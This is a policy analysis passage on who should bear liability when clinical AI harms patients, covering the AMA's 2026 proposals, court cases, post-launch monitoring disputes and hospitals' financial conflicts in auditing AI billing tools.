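The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a brief on liability for clinical AI on October 29, 2026. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. The AMA argues that physicians can't be the last safeguard when so much of a tool's design and use is outside their control, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

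Two weeks later the AMA went further, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. It called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended, and for rules requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. It also wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product to be held responsible for harmful errors.

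Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor in that position can earn money from its tool's advice without paying for the harm when the advice is bad. However, Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do.

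The AMA represents the doctors its proposal would protect. Broad protection from liability could make automation bias worse, because doctors who can't be sued for following a tool have less reason to question it. But the association's point about hidden inputs is a good one, since a doctor may have no way to know that a sensible-looking recommendation relied on incomplete laboratory results. Making hospitals liable for tools they impose seems the most useful part of the proposal here, because it would give them a financial reason to audit.

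Liability is a poor remedy for overtreatment. A patient who gets an unneeded filling or scan usually doesn't know it was unneeded, and the damages would rarely cover a lawyer's fee.

Hospitals and device makers also disagree about who should monitor a product after launch. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to do it, because many models are hard to inspect from outside. A hospital that leaves monitoring to the developer, however, relies on the party with a commercial stake in treatment. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties that add to companies' burden regardless of a product's actual risk.

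### When the hospital shares the vendor's gain

An audit protects patients only if the auditor wants to find the problem. In the invented trial, the hospital system billed $450,000 more with the tool on, and its finance department might well have called that a success. Real hospitals often face the same conflict. Richwine and colleagues found that 45% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to generate or suggest billing codes, where higher bills benefit both the hospital and the vendor. Some hospitals also own shares in their vendors.

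This objection is strong for coding software, dental X-ray tools and other tools that add services the buyer bills separately. It is weaker where the hospital receives one payment for a whole stay, because the hospital then bears the cost of unnecessary tests. But such a hospital may overlook a tool that recommends too little.

The False Claims Act partly corrects the billing incentive, because a hospital that ignores evidence of unsupported codes risks heavy penalties. It does much less to deter treatment that is unnecessary but defensible.

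A hospital can reduce the conflict of interest by keeping the audit separate from the staff responsible for revenue. Its compliance office or an outside reviewer could select the sample of charts and count errors in both directions, as in a fair audit of billing codes. Stanford Health Care's review process for AI already includes both an ethics assessment and a financial projection. If a hospital published this kind of projection with the audit, outsiders could see how much it stood to earn from the tool it approved.
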